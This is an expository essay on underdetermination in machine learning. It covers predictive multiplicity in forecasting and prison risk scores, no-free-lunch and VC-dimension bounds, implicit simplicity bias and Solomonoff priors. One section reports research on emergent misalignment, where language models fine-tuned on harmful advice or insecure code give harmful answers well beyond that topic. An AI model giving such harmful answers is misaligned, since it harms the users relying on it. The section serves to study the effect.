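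A forecast has many outputs, which gives equally accurate models more ways to differ. Suppose a quantity stays at 0 for four days. One model forecasts 1, −1, 1, −1 and another forecasts −1, 1, −1, 1. Both have an average absolute error of 1, but whenever one predicts a rise, the other predicts a fall. Two models that forecast a constant 1 and a constant −1 are just as far apart each day, yet both predict no change from one day to the next.

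Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, looked for such differences with 19 neural network designs on 11 public datasets, including electricity demand, exchange rates and weather. They kept every model whose validation error was within 5 percent of the best. On average, at least one of these models predicted a rise and another a fall at 80 percent of forecast steps. As in the toy case, the gap between two forecasts poorly predicted whether they moved in the same direction.

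The 80 percent figure makes the disagreement seem larger than it is, because it includes every step where even one of hundreds of models differed from the rest. The average share of models that disagreed with the majority was 20 percent. On some forecasts, though, the models split almost evenly. Of 173 near-best models for the price of Bitcoin, 75 predicted a rise over the following week and 98 a fall. For electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models placed the peak on the same evening and 167 on the next morning, a difference that would matter to anyone scheduling power stations.

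The models tended to disagree more where forecasting was harder. The minority was largest for exchange rates, at 41 percent. It was smallest, at 8 percent, for a set of US economic indicators, where the best models also had the smallest errors relative to a simple baseline. The even split over Bitcoin may just mean that none of the models could predict the price's direction.

### Why many good models may still agree

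Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk-assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009 to support decisions on parole and sentence conditions. For each of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, Singh and Castillo determined whether the person returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for 43 features, such as age at first offence and drug abuse, and predict a return if the total passes a threshold. A search produced 78 such models whose training errors were within about one percentage point of those of the scoring systems it started from, and whose error rates were similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

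The 78 models weighted the features very differently, but two models picked at random agreed on 91 percent of the 1,881 releases from 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent.

Singh and Castillo also proved how low agreement could be in the worst case. Let K be the number of models, μ the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and δ the fractional part of μ. The average agreement between pairs is at least

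1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. Suppose four models are each wrong about one of four cases. If all four are wrong about the same case, they always agree. If each is wrong about a different case, then on each case one model differs from the other three, and only three of the six pairs agree, which is the minimum of 50 percent. The original scoring systems were wrong on about 35 percent of the test cases. At that error rate, the formula gives a minimum agreement among 78 models of about 54 percent, far below the 91 percent observed.

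The models agreed so often because they were mostly wrong about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people with scores close to the threshold, where a small change in the points can alter the prediction. Most sensible ways of awarding points give the same prediction for a person far from the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their constraints also increased agreement. They did not allow a warning sign to lower anyone's score, and they kept only models with similar error rates across groups. Earlier studies of COMPAS, an American risk-assessment tool, had no such constraints and often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo's explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without the constraints.

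The 91 percent may also be too high for the full Rashomon set. All 78 models came from the same training set and from searches that stopped before finding the best possible solution. Singh and Castillo point out that an equally good model outside their collection might give a different prediction for a particular person.

Accuracy on a held-out test limits how much two models can disagree on similar inputs. They can differ only where at least one is wrong, so if each is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, they differ on at most 2 percent. If each is wrong on 35 percent, they could differ on as many as 70 percent. How much they actually differ depends on whether their errors overlap. Held-out accuracy sets no such limit on shifted data, which is why 50 copies of an image classifier could be almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differ widely in accuracy on pixelated ones.

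Models can also agree and be wrong. If the 78 prison models were each wrong on about 35 percent of cases and disagreed on about 30 percent, they must all have been wrong on at least about 5 percent. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use disagreement to decide which cases a human expert should review. They average the outputs of several near-best models, and refer a case to the expert if the average is close to the threshold or the models' outputs change when the input changes slightly. In tests with language models, this method let through far fewer errors than checking a single model, but referred moderately more cases. They acknowledge that such checks can miss errors that the models share.

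### Does choosing among equals involve values?

Some philosophers conclude from underdetermination that moral or political values must help choose among models that fit equally well, and so no learning algorithm can be value-free. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg examines two versions of this argument and accepts part of the conclusion.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that science cannot be kept value-free by allowing only "epistemic" values, those that serve the search for truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. Her reason is that no clean line separates these from social values. In one of her examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored the differences between male and female metabolism, and women took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard case was simple, but it was also a social assumption.

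Ravit Dotan reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the no-free-lunch theorem. If expected accuracy cannot settle the choice, other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, need a justification that does not rely on accuracy. Dotan considers non-epistemic values natural candidates to supplement accuracy.

Sterkenburg thinks both arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. Social values cannot supply the ultimate justification that Hume found missing, or they would have solved his problem. A researcher can also have ordinary factual reasons for an assumption. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of the rest. This belief is about crystals, even if it is false. Similarly, a researcher may choose a hypothesis class because it seems likely to contain an accurate model.

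He agrees, however, that in practice non-epistemic considerations always play a part too. Designers choose some priors partly because a computer can handle them, and theorists often assume that all examples come independently from one distribution partly because this makes the mathematics easier. Saving computing time is not a moral or political aim, so this conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Random seeds fit neither account well, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another before testing the results.

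Johnson also argues that someone has to decide which errors are worse, an argument Sterkenburg mostly sets aside. For example, a program that detects people can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car. Sterkenburg prefers to treat the choice of loss function, and any fairness requirement, as part of stating the problem. On that view, values help define what counts as a good model, and underdetermination concerns how to find one.

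In the prison study, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the original scoring systems, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to return to prison from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 percent. The average of the two error rates hardly changed, so it gives little reason to prefer either policy. A prison service choosing between them has to weigh inmates' liberty against public safety.

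## What does learning theory guarantee once a hypothesis class is chosen?

Given a hypothesis class and enough examples, learning theorists can prove a limit on how much worse the learned function will be than the best function in that class. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out any guarantee that covers every target function. If even the best function in the class matches the target poorly, the guarantee still holds, but the learned function will match it poorly too.

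### Independent examples

The guarantees assume that training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes independently from the same fixed distribution. They also assume that future inputs come from that distribution. The newcomer on the island satisfies both assumptions by sampling papayas at random from the whole market and later eating papayas from the same market. Sampling from only one tree would violate them, because a hundred fruits from one tree may provide little more information than five.

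*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the i.i.d. assumption a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. It is not enough on its own, because it does not limit the target function, and the no-free-lunch theorem also holds for i.i.d. examples.

### A bound for finite classes

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite and contains the target, and the learner returns some function in H that fits all m examples. Given a tolerance ε, we call a function bad if its probability of error on a new input is more than ε.

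A bad function gives the right output for one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than a small number δ, and solving for m, gives

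m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in H that fits them has an error of at most ε. Several functions may still fit the examples, but it hardly matters which one the learner returns. The probability δ allows for unlucky samples, since a newcomer might happen to try only bad papayas even if most on the island are tasty.

For example, suppose the newcomer records ten yes-or-no features of each papaya, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. One class consists of conjunctions, such as "tasty if soft and not green". A conjunction requires, forbids or ignores each feature, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 of them, and the rule that no papaya is tasty makes 59,050. Another class consists of parity rules, such as "tasty if an odd number of these four features are present". There is one for each subset of the features, so 1,024 in all.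 The table shows how many examples are enough for an error of at most 10 percent (ε = 0.1) with 95 percent probability (δ = 0.05).

| Hypothesis class | Number of functions | Natural logarithm of that number | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rules | 1,024 | 6.9 | about 100 |
| Conjunctions | 59,050 | 11.0 | about 140 |
| All functions | 2^1024 | 709.8 | about 7,130 |

For the class of all functions, the bound of 7,130 papayas is larger than the number of possible inputs, 1,024. If all inputs are equally likely, a random sample of that size misses only about one kind of papaya on average, so the learner can look up almost every answer in the sample. A sample of 140 covers at most 140 kinds, but it is enough if the learner can rely on the target being a conjunction.

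The bound depends only on the number of functions in the class, so it is lower for parity rules than for conjunctions, even though nobody expects fruit to follow a parity rule. The bound is not evidence that either class contains the target.

### Why this does not contradict no free lunch

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also state their no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns training sets smaller than half the number of possible inputs, as a probability. For every learner, some target gives at least one chance in seven of an error of 1/8 or more. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, give a version for the expected error. If there are N possible inputs, every learner has some target on which its expected error is at least

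1/2 − m/(2N)

Memorising m examples out of N possible inputs can lower a learner's expected error by at most m/(2N). With 140 examples and 1,024 inputs, the expected error is at least 43 percent.

If the target is a conjunction, a learner that uses conjunctions has a 95 percent chance of an error below about 10 percent after the same 140 examples. Both results are true because the targets this learner fails on are not conjunctions, which make up only a tiny fraction of the 2^1024 functions.

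### When the class may not contain the target

The newcomer can rarely be sure that the class contains the target, and papayas with identical features may taste different. The usual method is then empirical risk minimisation, which returns the function in H with the smallest training error. The goal is an error close to that of the best function in H, even if that function predicts poorly.

The proof relies on uniform convergence, meaning that the training errors of all the functions in H are close to their expected errors at the same time. For a finite class and a loss between 0 and 1, the training errors are all within ε of the expected errors, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

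m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

For the 59,050 conjunctions, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 734 examples are enough to keep every conjunction's training error within ε of its true error. The function with the smallest training error is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its own training error may be ε too low and the best function's may be ε too high. Getting within 0.1 of the best conjunction therefore requires ε = 0.05 and 2,935 examples, about twenty times as many as when the target was known to be a conjunction. These numbers are sufficient for any distribution of inputs, and many real problems need far fewer.

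Uniform convergence also helps reveal a badly chosen class. Suppose the target is the parity rule on all ten features and all inputs are equally likely. The best conjunction is then wrong on 49.9 percent of inputs. With 734 examples, there is a 95 percent chance that every conjunction has a training error of at least 39.9 percent, so the newcomer can see that conjunctions do not work. The newcomer would get no such warning with the class of all functions at this sample size, because some function in that class fits the examples whatever the target is.

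The same formula applies to a held-out test of a single function, with |H| = 1. It gives 185 test examples to estimate the function's error rate within ten percentage points, whatever class the function came from. But a researcher who tests hundreds of functions and keeps the best has to count all of them in |H|, which is why passing a test on two inputs was weak evidence for the functions modulo 19.

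### VC dimension

Counting functions does not work for infinite classes, such as the newcomer's original rules. Each of those rules sets limits on colour and softness, so it forms a rectangle on a chart of the two. A learner can still handle this class by choosing the smallest rectangle that contains every tasty papaya seen so far. If one of the rectangles in the class determines taste, the chosen rectangle lies inside it, and all the errors fall in the gap between them.

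We can bound the gap by drawing a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to contain a share ε/4 of the island's papayas. If the sample includes a papaya from each strip, the guessed rectangle extends into all four, so the gap contains at most a share ε. A sample of m papayas misses at least one strip with probability at most 4e^(−εm/4), so 176 papayas are enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

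Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a general measure for classes of yes-or-no functions, now called the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning yes or no to them, some function in the class produces exactly those outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

Rules of the form "tasty if softer than a" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label one papaya either way, but cannot accept the harder of two papayas and reject the softer. Rectangles have a VC dimension of 4. Any set of five points has a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point, which leaves at least one other. A rectangle that contains these extreme points also contains the rest, so no rectangle can accept the extreme points and reject the others.

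The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the sine curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a large α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* defines a class as learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class, whatever the distribution. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning is that, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, a class of yes-or-no functions is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d/ε when the class contains the target and as d/ε² when it may not.

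A class with infinite VC dimension cannot be learned because of the no-free-lunch result. If a class shatters a set of 2m inputs, then m examples from that set leave at least m inputs on which the functions that fit the examples take every combination of outputs. The counting argument by Ebtekar and colleagues therefore applies to those inputs, and the examples give no reason to prefer one output over another.

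A class with finite VC dimension can be learned because it produces relatively few patterns of labels. On 20 papayas of different softness, the rules "softer than a" give only 21 of the 2^20 (about a million) possible patterns. For any class with finite VC dimension, the number of patterns on m examples grows no faster than a power of m, so theorists can adapt the argument for finite classes. Gerbelot and colleagues connect this with falsification, arguing that learning becomes possible when examples can contradict the class.

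### Estimation error and approximation error

The expected error of the function h that the learner returns has two parts:

L(h) = min L(h′) + [L(h) − min L(h′)]

Both minima are over all functions h′ in H. The minimum is the approximation error, the error of the best function in the class. The bracketed term is the estimation error, which is how much worse the learner's choice is than that function.

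Suppose a papaya is tasty when exactly one of two features is present, and all inputs are equally likely. The best conjunction, which requires one feature and forbids the other, is wrong on 25 percent of papayas. By the earlier bound, a learner with 2,935 examples has a 95 percent chance of getting an error of at most 35 percent. A million examples would bring the error very close to 25 percent, but no amount of data would bring it below that.

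A richer class may have a smaller approximation error but usually needs more examples. If the newcomer adds three more measured features to colour and softness, the rectangle becomes a five-dimensional box with ten sides. The argument with strips then requires 530 papayas instead of 176. The extra features are worth having only if taste depends on them.

Learning theory bounds the estimation error in advance but has no comparable bound for the approximation error. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that choosing a class with a small approximation error depends partly on knowledge of the subject, and that the analysis of this choice remains informal. The newcomer expects some rectangle to predict taste because other fruits are ripe within a range of colour and softness. Training error and held-out tests can show that this expectation was wrong, but they do not supply a better class.

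More i.i.d. data will eventually let a learner find a function about as good as the best in a learnable class, on inputs like those sampled. More data will not improve the class, and may not determine how to label other inputs. If the market never sells green papayas, two rectangles that differ only in the green region have the same expected error, and no number of market papayas will show which is right. The guarantee also covers only the average error over inputs, so a function with an error of 2 percent may be wrong about every papaya of a variety that makes up 2 percent of the market.

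### How weak can the assumption be?

Gerbelot and colleagues describe a class so broad that they call it a free lunch. It contains every function that some program of at most T bits can compute. There are fewer than 2^(T+1) such programs, so for T = 10,000 the finite-class bound is about 69,000 examples with the same ε and δ. The researcher need only assume that someone could have written a short program for the task. However, no algorithm can always find the program with the smallest training error. Limiting the programs' running time makes the search possible in principle, but it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

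A guarantee can also rest on an assumption about the data instead of the class. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a bound on the gap between training error and expected error that does not depend on model size. It holds for any method whose result does not depend on the order of the examples, as long as the loss is bounded. The bound depends on the Rényi entropy of the data, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible examples. The exponential of this entropy acts as an effective number of different examples. It equals N when N examples are equally likely and is much smaller when a few dominate. The gap is small when the training set is large compared with this number. Suzuki and Wang also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions, by which learning without further assumptions requires on the order of this many examples.

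This result is most useful when the same examples recur. With 1,024 equally likely kinds of papaya, it requires the newcomer to see a large share of them, which is close to memorising. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so their effective number is probably far larger than any training set. A learner that does well on new photographs must then rely on some relation between different images, which the entropy does not measure.

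### Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer to the sceptic

Theorists can prove that some learning algorithms are better than others, even though Wolpert's theorem implies that all are equally good on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by distinguishing two meanings of "learning algorithm". In Wolpert's theorem, an algorithm is a rule that takes only a training set and produces predictions. Many standard methods also require what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model: a hypothesis class for empirical risk minimisation, a prior for Bayesian learning, or a list of methods to compare for cross-validation.

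On this view, empirical risk minimisation favours no particular predictions about papayas until someone supplies a class. Its inductive bias depends on that class, so it differs between conjunctions and parity rules. The method can reasonably be expected only to do well relative to the class it receives, and the theorems establish that it does. For a finite class H and m training examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2m)), or about 6 percentage points for conjunctions and 1,400 examples. Maximising training error, which is analogous to anti-cross-validation, leads towards the worst function in the class, so anyone who has settled on a class has a reason to minimise training error.

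The argument for Bayesian learning is similar. Someone whose prior expresses their real beliefs must expect the Bayesian prediction to be the most accurate.

This answers a sceptic who claims that a standard method is no better justified than its opposite. A sceptic can still ask what justifies the choice of class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying it takes another inference, whose own assumptions need justifying in turn. These justifications soon fall outside machine learning, since the newcomer assumes a rectangle because of experience with other fruit. The sceptic is then asking Hume's original question. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds a chain of specific assumptions less troubling than one enormous, untestable assumption about nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the appeal of this view but do not think it settles the matter.

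The i.i.d. assumption also needs a defence. A possible objection is that minimising training error already presupposes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald correctly reply that this presupposition is part of the stated learning problem, which includes i.i.d. sampling. But whichever class the researcher picks, they still assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and a bad harvest could make that false.

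The argument therefore shifts the sceptic's question more than it answers it. It is still useful in practice, because a few hundred papayas can show whether any rectangle predicts taste in this market, as long as the market stays the same.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that neural networks fit this account less well, because it is hard to separate the method from the model. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 functions, for which the finite-class bound is about 222 million examples. Large networks often predict well after training on far fewer examples than such bounds require. Their success must then depend on which function the training procedure reaches among the many that fit the data, and no researcher explicitly supplied that preference.

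## Can a general preference for simple functions replace specific knowledge?

If training procedures favour simple functions even when the researcher states no preference, and simple functions tend to predict well, the researcher might need to know little about the particular problem.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a learner uses functions of the form f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂ and has one training example, with input (2, 1) and output 2. Every pair (a, b) with 2a + b = 2 fits this example. The table shows four ways of choosing a pair and the prediction each one gives for the new input (1, 3).

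| How the learner chooses | a | b | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The pairs (a, b) that fit form the straight line 2a + b = 2. The point on that line nearest to (0, 0) has the smallest sum of squares. It has the form (2t, t), so 5t = 2 and t = 0.4, which gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.4. The smallest sum of absolute values is at a = 1 and b = 0, because a unit of a adds twice as much to the output as a unit of b.

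Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has no penalty. It changes a and b in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error (2a + b − 2)², that direction is always a multiple of (2, 1). A learner that starts at (0, 0) therefore moves along the points (2t, t) until it reaches (0.8, 0.4). A learner that starts at (0, 2) already has zero error and stays there. One that starts at (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.8) and predicts 3.

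In each case, gradient descent ends at the pair of weights that fits the data and is closest to where it started, so it prefers small weights only if it starts at zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that extends this to any linear model with at least as many features as examples. They call such a preference implicit because nobody designed the method to have it.

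### Benign interpolation

Zhang's team also trained standard image-recognition networks on photographs with correct labels and on the same photographs with random labels. The networks fitted both sets almost perfectly, but only those trained on correct labels did well on held-out photographs, because the random labels had no pattern to learn. If these networks could learn only a small class of functions, they could not have fitted the random labels, so the classical bounds do not explain their success. Regularisation does not explain it either, because the networks were only slightly less accurate when the researchers switched off three common forms of it.

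Benign interpolation means fitting every training example perfectly, including any mislabeled ones, and still predicting well on new inputs. Suppose noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on 10 percent of inputs. A model with no training errors then has an expected error at least 10 percentage points above its training error, however many examples it was trained on.

Fitting the noise can still do little harm. In a 2021 analysis of linear regression with many features, Bartlett and colleagues split the learned function into a smooth part that is useful for prediction and a spiky part that makes the function pass through the noisy training points but has little effect elsewhere.

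A related phenomenon is double descent. As a model grows, its error on new inputs first falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit all the examples, and then falls again. One explanation is that a larger model offers more functions that fit the examples. With x₁ alone, the only fit to the example above is a = 1, with a sum of squares of 1. Adding x₂ allows a fit with a sum of squares of 0.8. The smaller sum helps only if smaller weights predict better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces both phenomena with linear models, so neither is peculiar to neural networks.

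### Evidence that neural networks favour simple functions

Seven yes-or-no variables have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) sampled 100 million random settings of the weights in ten-layer networks and recorded which function each setting computed. Individual simple functions, whose lists of outputs compress well, turned up far more often than individual complicated ones. If all functions were equally likely, hardly any would have turned up twice. The preference was weaker when the random weights were very large, and complicated functions then made up most of the draws because there are so many of them.

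These networks were untrained, so gradient descent cannot be the source of the preference. The preference arises partly because many weight settings compute the same simple function. For instance, if the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Wilson cites experiments that drew random weights until a network fit the data. These networks predicted new examples about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

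An explicit penalty can also be a poor guide to what a network learns. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise, for targets that depend on only a few directions in a large input space. The method's penalty discourages concentrated weights, but the paper proves that when the noise is low, the weights still concentrate near the relevant directions.

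### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that researchers should stop restricting the hypothesis class to avoid overfitting. They should allow a very flexible class and add a preference for simple functions, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of high degree, Σ wⱼxʲ, with the penalty

Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ > 1

The penalty grows with the power of x, so the learner uses high powers only when low ones do not fit. Wilson compared a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty to an unpenalised one and to a quadratic, on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the others at every training set size. With a similar penalty, a polynomial of degree 150 fit structured data reasonably well, but could also fit pure noise exactly.

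He supports the argument with a bound that replaces the size of the class with a prior P(h). For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a function with a prior of 2^−100 has an expected error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. For a function with a prior of 2^−10,000, the margin is 59 points, which is too large to be useful.

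One possible prior assigns a probability of about 2^−C to a function whose compressed description takes C bits. A network with millions of weights can have a short compressed description, and Wilson reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do. For one network with millions of weights, he cites a bound based on this general kind of prior, which limits the error on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 16.6 percent with 95 percent probability.

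The bound holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours complicated functions. But prior probabilities sum to at most 1, so no more than 2^100 functions can have a prior of 2^−100 or higher. A researcher who gives high priors to parity rules gets a good guarantee only if some parity rule fits the data. Similarly, a preference for simple functions gives a good guarantee only if a simple function fits.

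### Tasks where the simplicity preference hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks that need more complicated functions. Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity preference to ReLU, so the researchers learned a new activation function for each task. They repeatedly trained small networks from fresh random weights, then adjusted the activation function to reduce error on examples held back from that training. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

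On four standard image-classification sets, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that many researchers already use. When the networks had to give the same answers as numbers on a scale, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing a category, ReLU networks did much worse. The learned activation functions improved them, and the more complex networks were more accurate.

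The team also tested 16 tabular datasets, with columns such as dates and categories. A small change in such an input, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the output abruptly. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees on these datasets, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. But the best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets simple functions and ReLU did well.

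ReLU is also poorly suited to modular arithmetic, as in the modulo-19 example. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation function shaped roughly like a sine wave reached high accuracy about ten times faster than a ReLU network. A single activation function learned on 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5 percent accuracy across them, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU.

Another experiment used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training set, either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, which is simpler, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph, although with enough training they again relied mainly on the digit. To find that activation function, the researchers needed validation pictures in which only the photograph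 predicted the label, because the original training set gave no evidence about which half mattered.

Teney and colleagues accept that the simplicity preference works well on average. Their networks were small, and larger designs may already weaken this preference. Still, the results are evidence against using one preference for every task.

### Narrow and general behaviour in language models

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model further on a small set of examples, can also leave the function undetermined. Suppose every example is a medical question with a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers only about medicine fits these examples, and so does one that gives harmful answers about everything. In practice, fine-tuning on such examples often produces harmful behaviour far beyond their topic, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

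Betley and colleagues first found the effect after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. Turner and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits Turner, Soligo and their colleagues with showing that it occurs across model families and sizes. It occurs even when fine-tuning can only change a model's weights by adding a rank-1 matrix, which is the product of one column and one row of numbers. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues argued that the broad behaviour is easier to induce than behaviour confined to the topic of the examples.

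Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach the narrow solution by testing 29 schedules for the size of the training steps, using one model and one kind of data. None produced a model that both fitted the training examples as well as the original run did and behaved better on other topics. This supports the idea that training favours the general solution, but other ways of training might still find the narrow one.

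However, the behaviour spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave worse answers to prompts closer to the training data. They tested 822 varied prompts on 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal response to each prompt was from its average response to the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for evil. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, which probably makes the relation look stronger than it is for single prompts.

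The form of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They also questioned an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets change internally in nearly the same direction. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

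*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The behavior the model learned seems to depend on which prompts it already represented as similar. A preference for simplicity might explain why harmful answers spread beyond the training topic, since "give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about medicine". But if the model had learned a fully general rule, its answers would not depend so much on how far a prompt is from the training data, or on whether the examples were code or advice.

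### Solomonoff's prior

A more ambitious proposal is to prefer simplicity in every problem, with a definition of simplicity that does not come from any one subject. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior, based on computer programs. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its program. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

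M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum includes every program p that makes the output begin with x, except those that merely extend another such program, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 20-bit program adds about one millionth to the sum, and a 40-bit program about one trillionth. No program can compute M exactly. We can apply the prior to a function with yes-or-no outputs by writing its outputs in order as a string and giving the computer the list of inputs.

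Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replace the even distribution in the no-free-lunch theorem with this prior. They suppose the learner has seen all but k of the 2^n possible inputs. If every label so far is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it uses a rule that does no worse than chance. The function that always gives 1 has a short program, so as n grows its prior stays above a fixed positive value, while the other functions that give 1 on every input seen become less probable. The expected error is therefore below one half for large enough n.

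Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since it only beats chance. They prove a more useful bound for a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with the examples. If the training inputs are a small random share of all inputs, its error on the rest is at most about

2K/m

where K is the complexity of the target in bits and m is the number of training examples. For a 100-bit target and 10,000 examples, this is 2 percent. The exact bound also includes constants of perhaps 100 to 500 bits each. Two constants of 300 bits would raise the figure to about 8 percent.

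Another of their examples shows that the training inputs have to be well spread. The inputs are the 16 four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and each one's label is its first digit. The first eight all have the label 0. If a learner sees only those, the simplest consistent function is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. A random selection of inputs would very likely have revealed the rule.

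*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach by arguing that it assumes only that the world has some structure, without specifying which kind. This assumption is much weaker than a hypothesis class, but it still rules out the even distribution, and the learner's success depends on it.

### Simple in which language?

Changing the programming language changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. This constant matters little for very long strings, but training sets are finite, and it can be larger than the difference in length between the shortest programs for two candidate functions. For example, one language might have a one-symbol command for the cubic modulo 19 but require a long program for the line. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always give the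 shortest names to the most probable functions.

Even in the two-unknown example, the prediction depends on the researcher's choice of units. If the researcher measures x₂ in a unit ten times smaller, the training input changes from (2, 1) to (2, 10) and the new input from (1, 3) to (1, 30). The solution with the smallest sum of squares then predicts about 5.8 instead of 2, although the problem is the same.

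Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. They give the computer access to a store of information, q, which might contain programming languages, textbooks and datasets. A function is accessible if a short program can produce it with the help of q. For someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet*, the play's title is enough to specify its whole text. Each store q gives a new prior, M^q.

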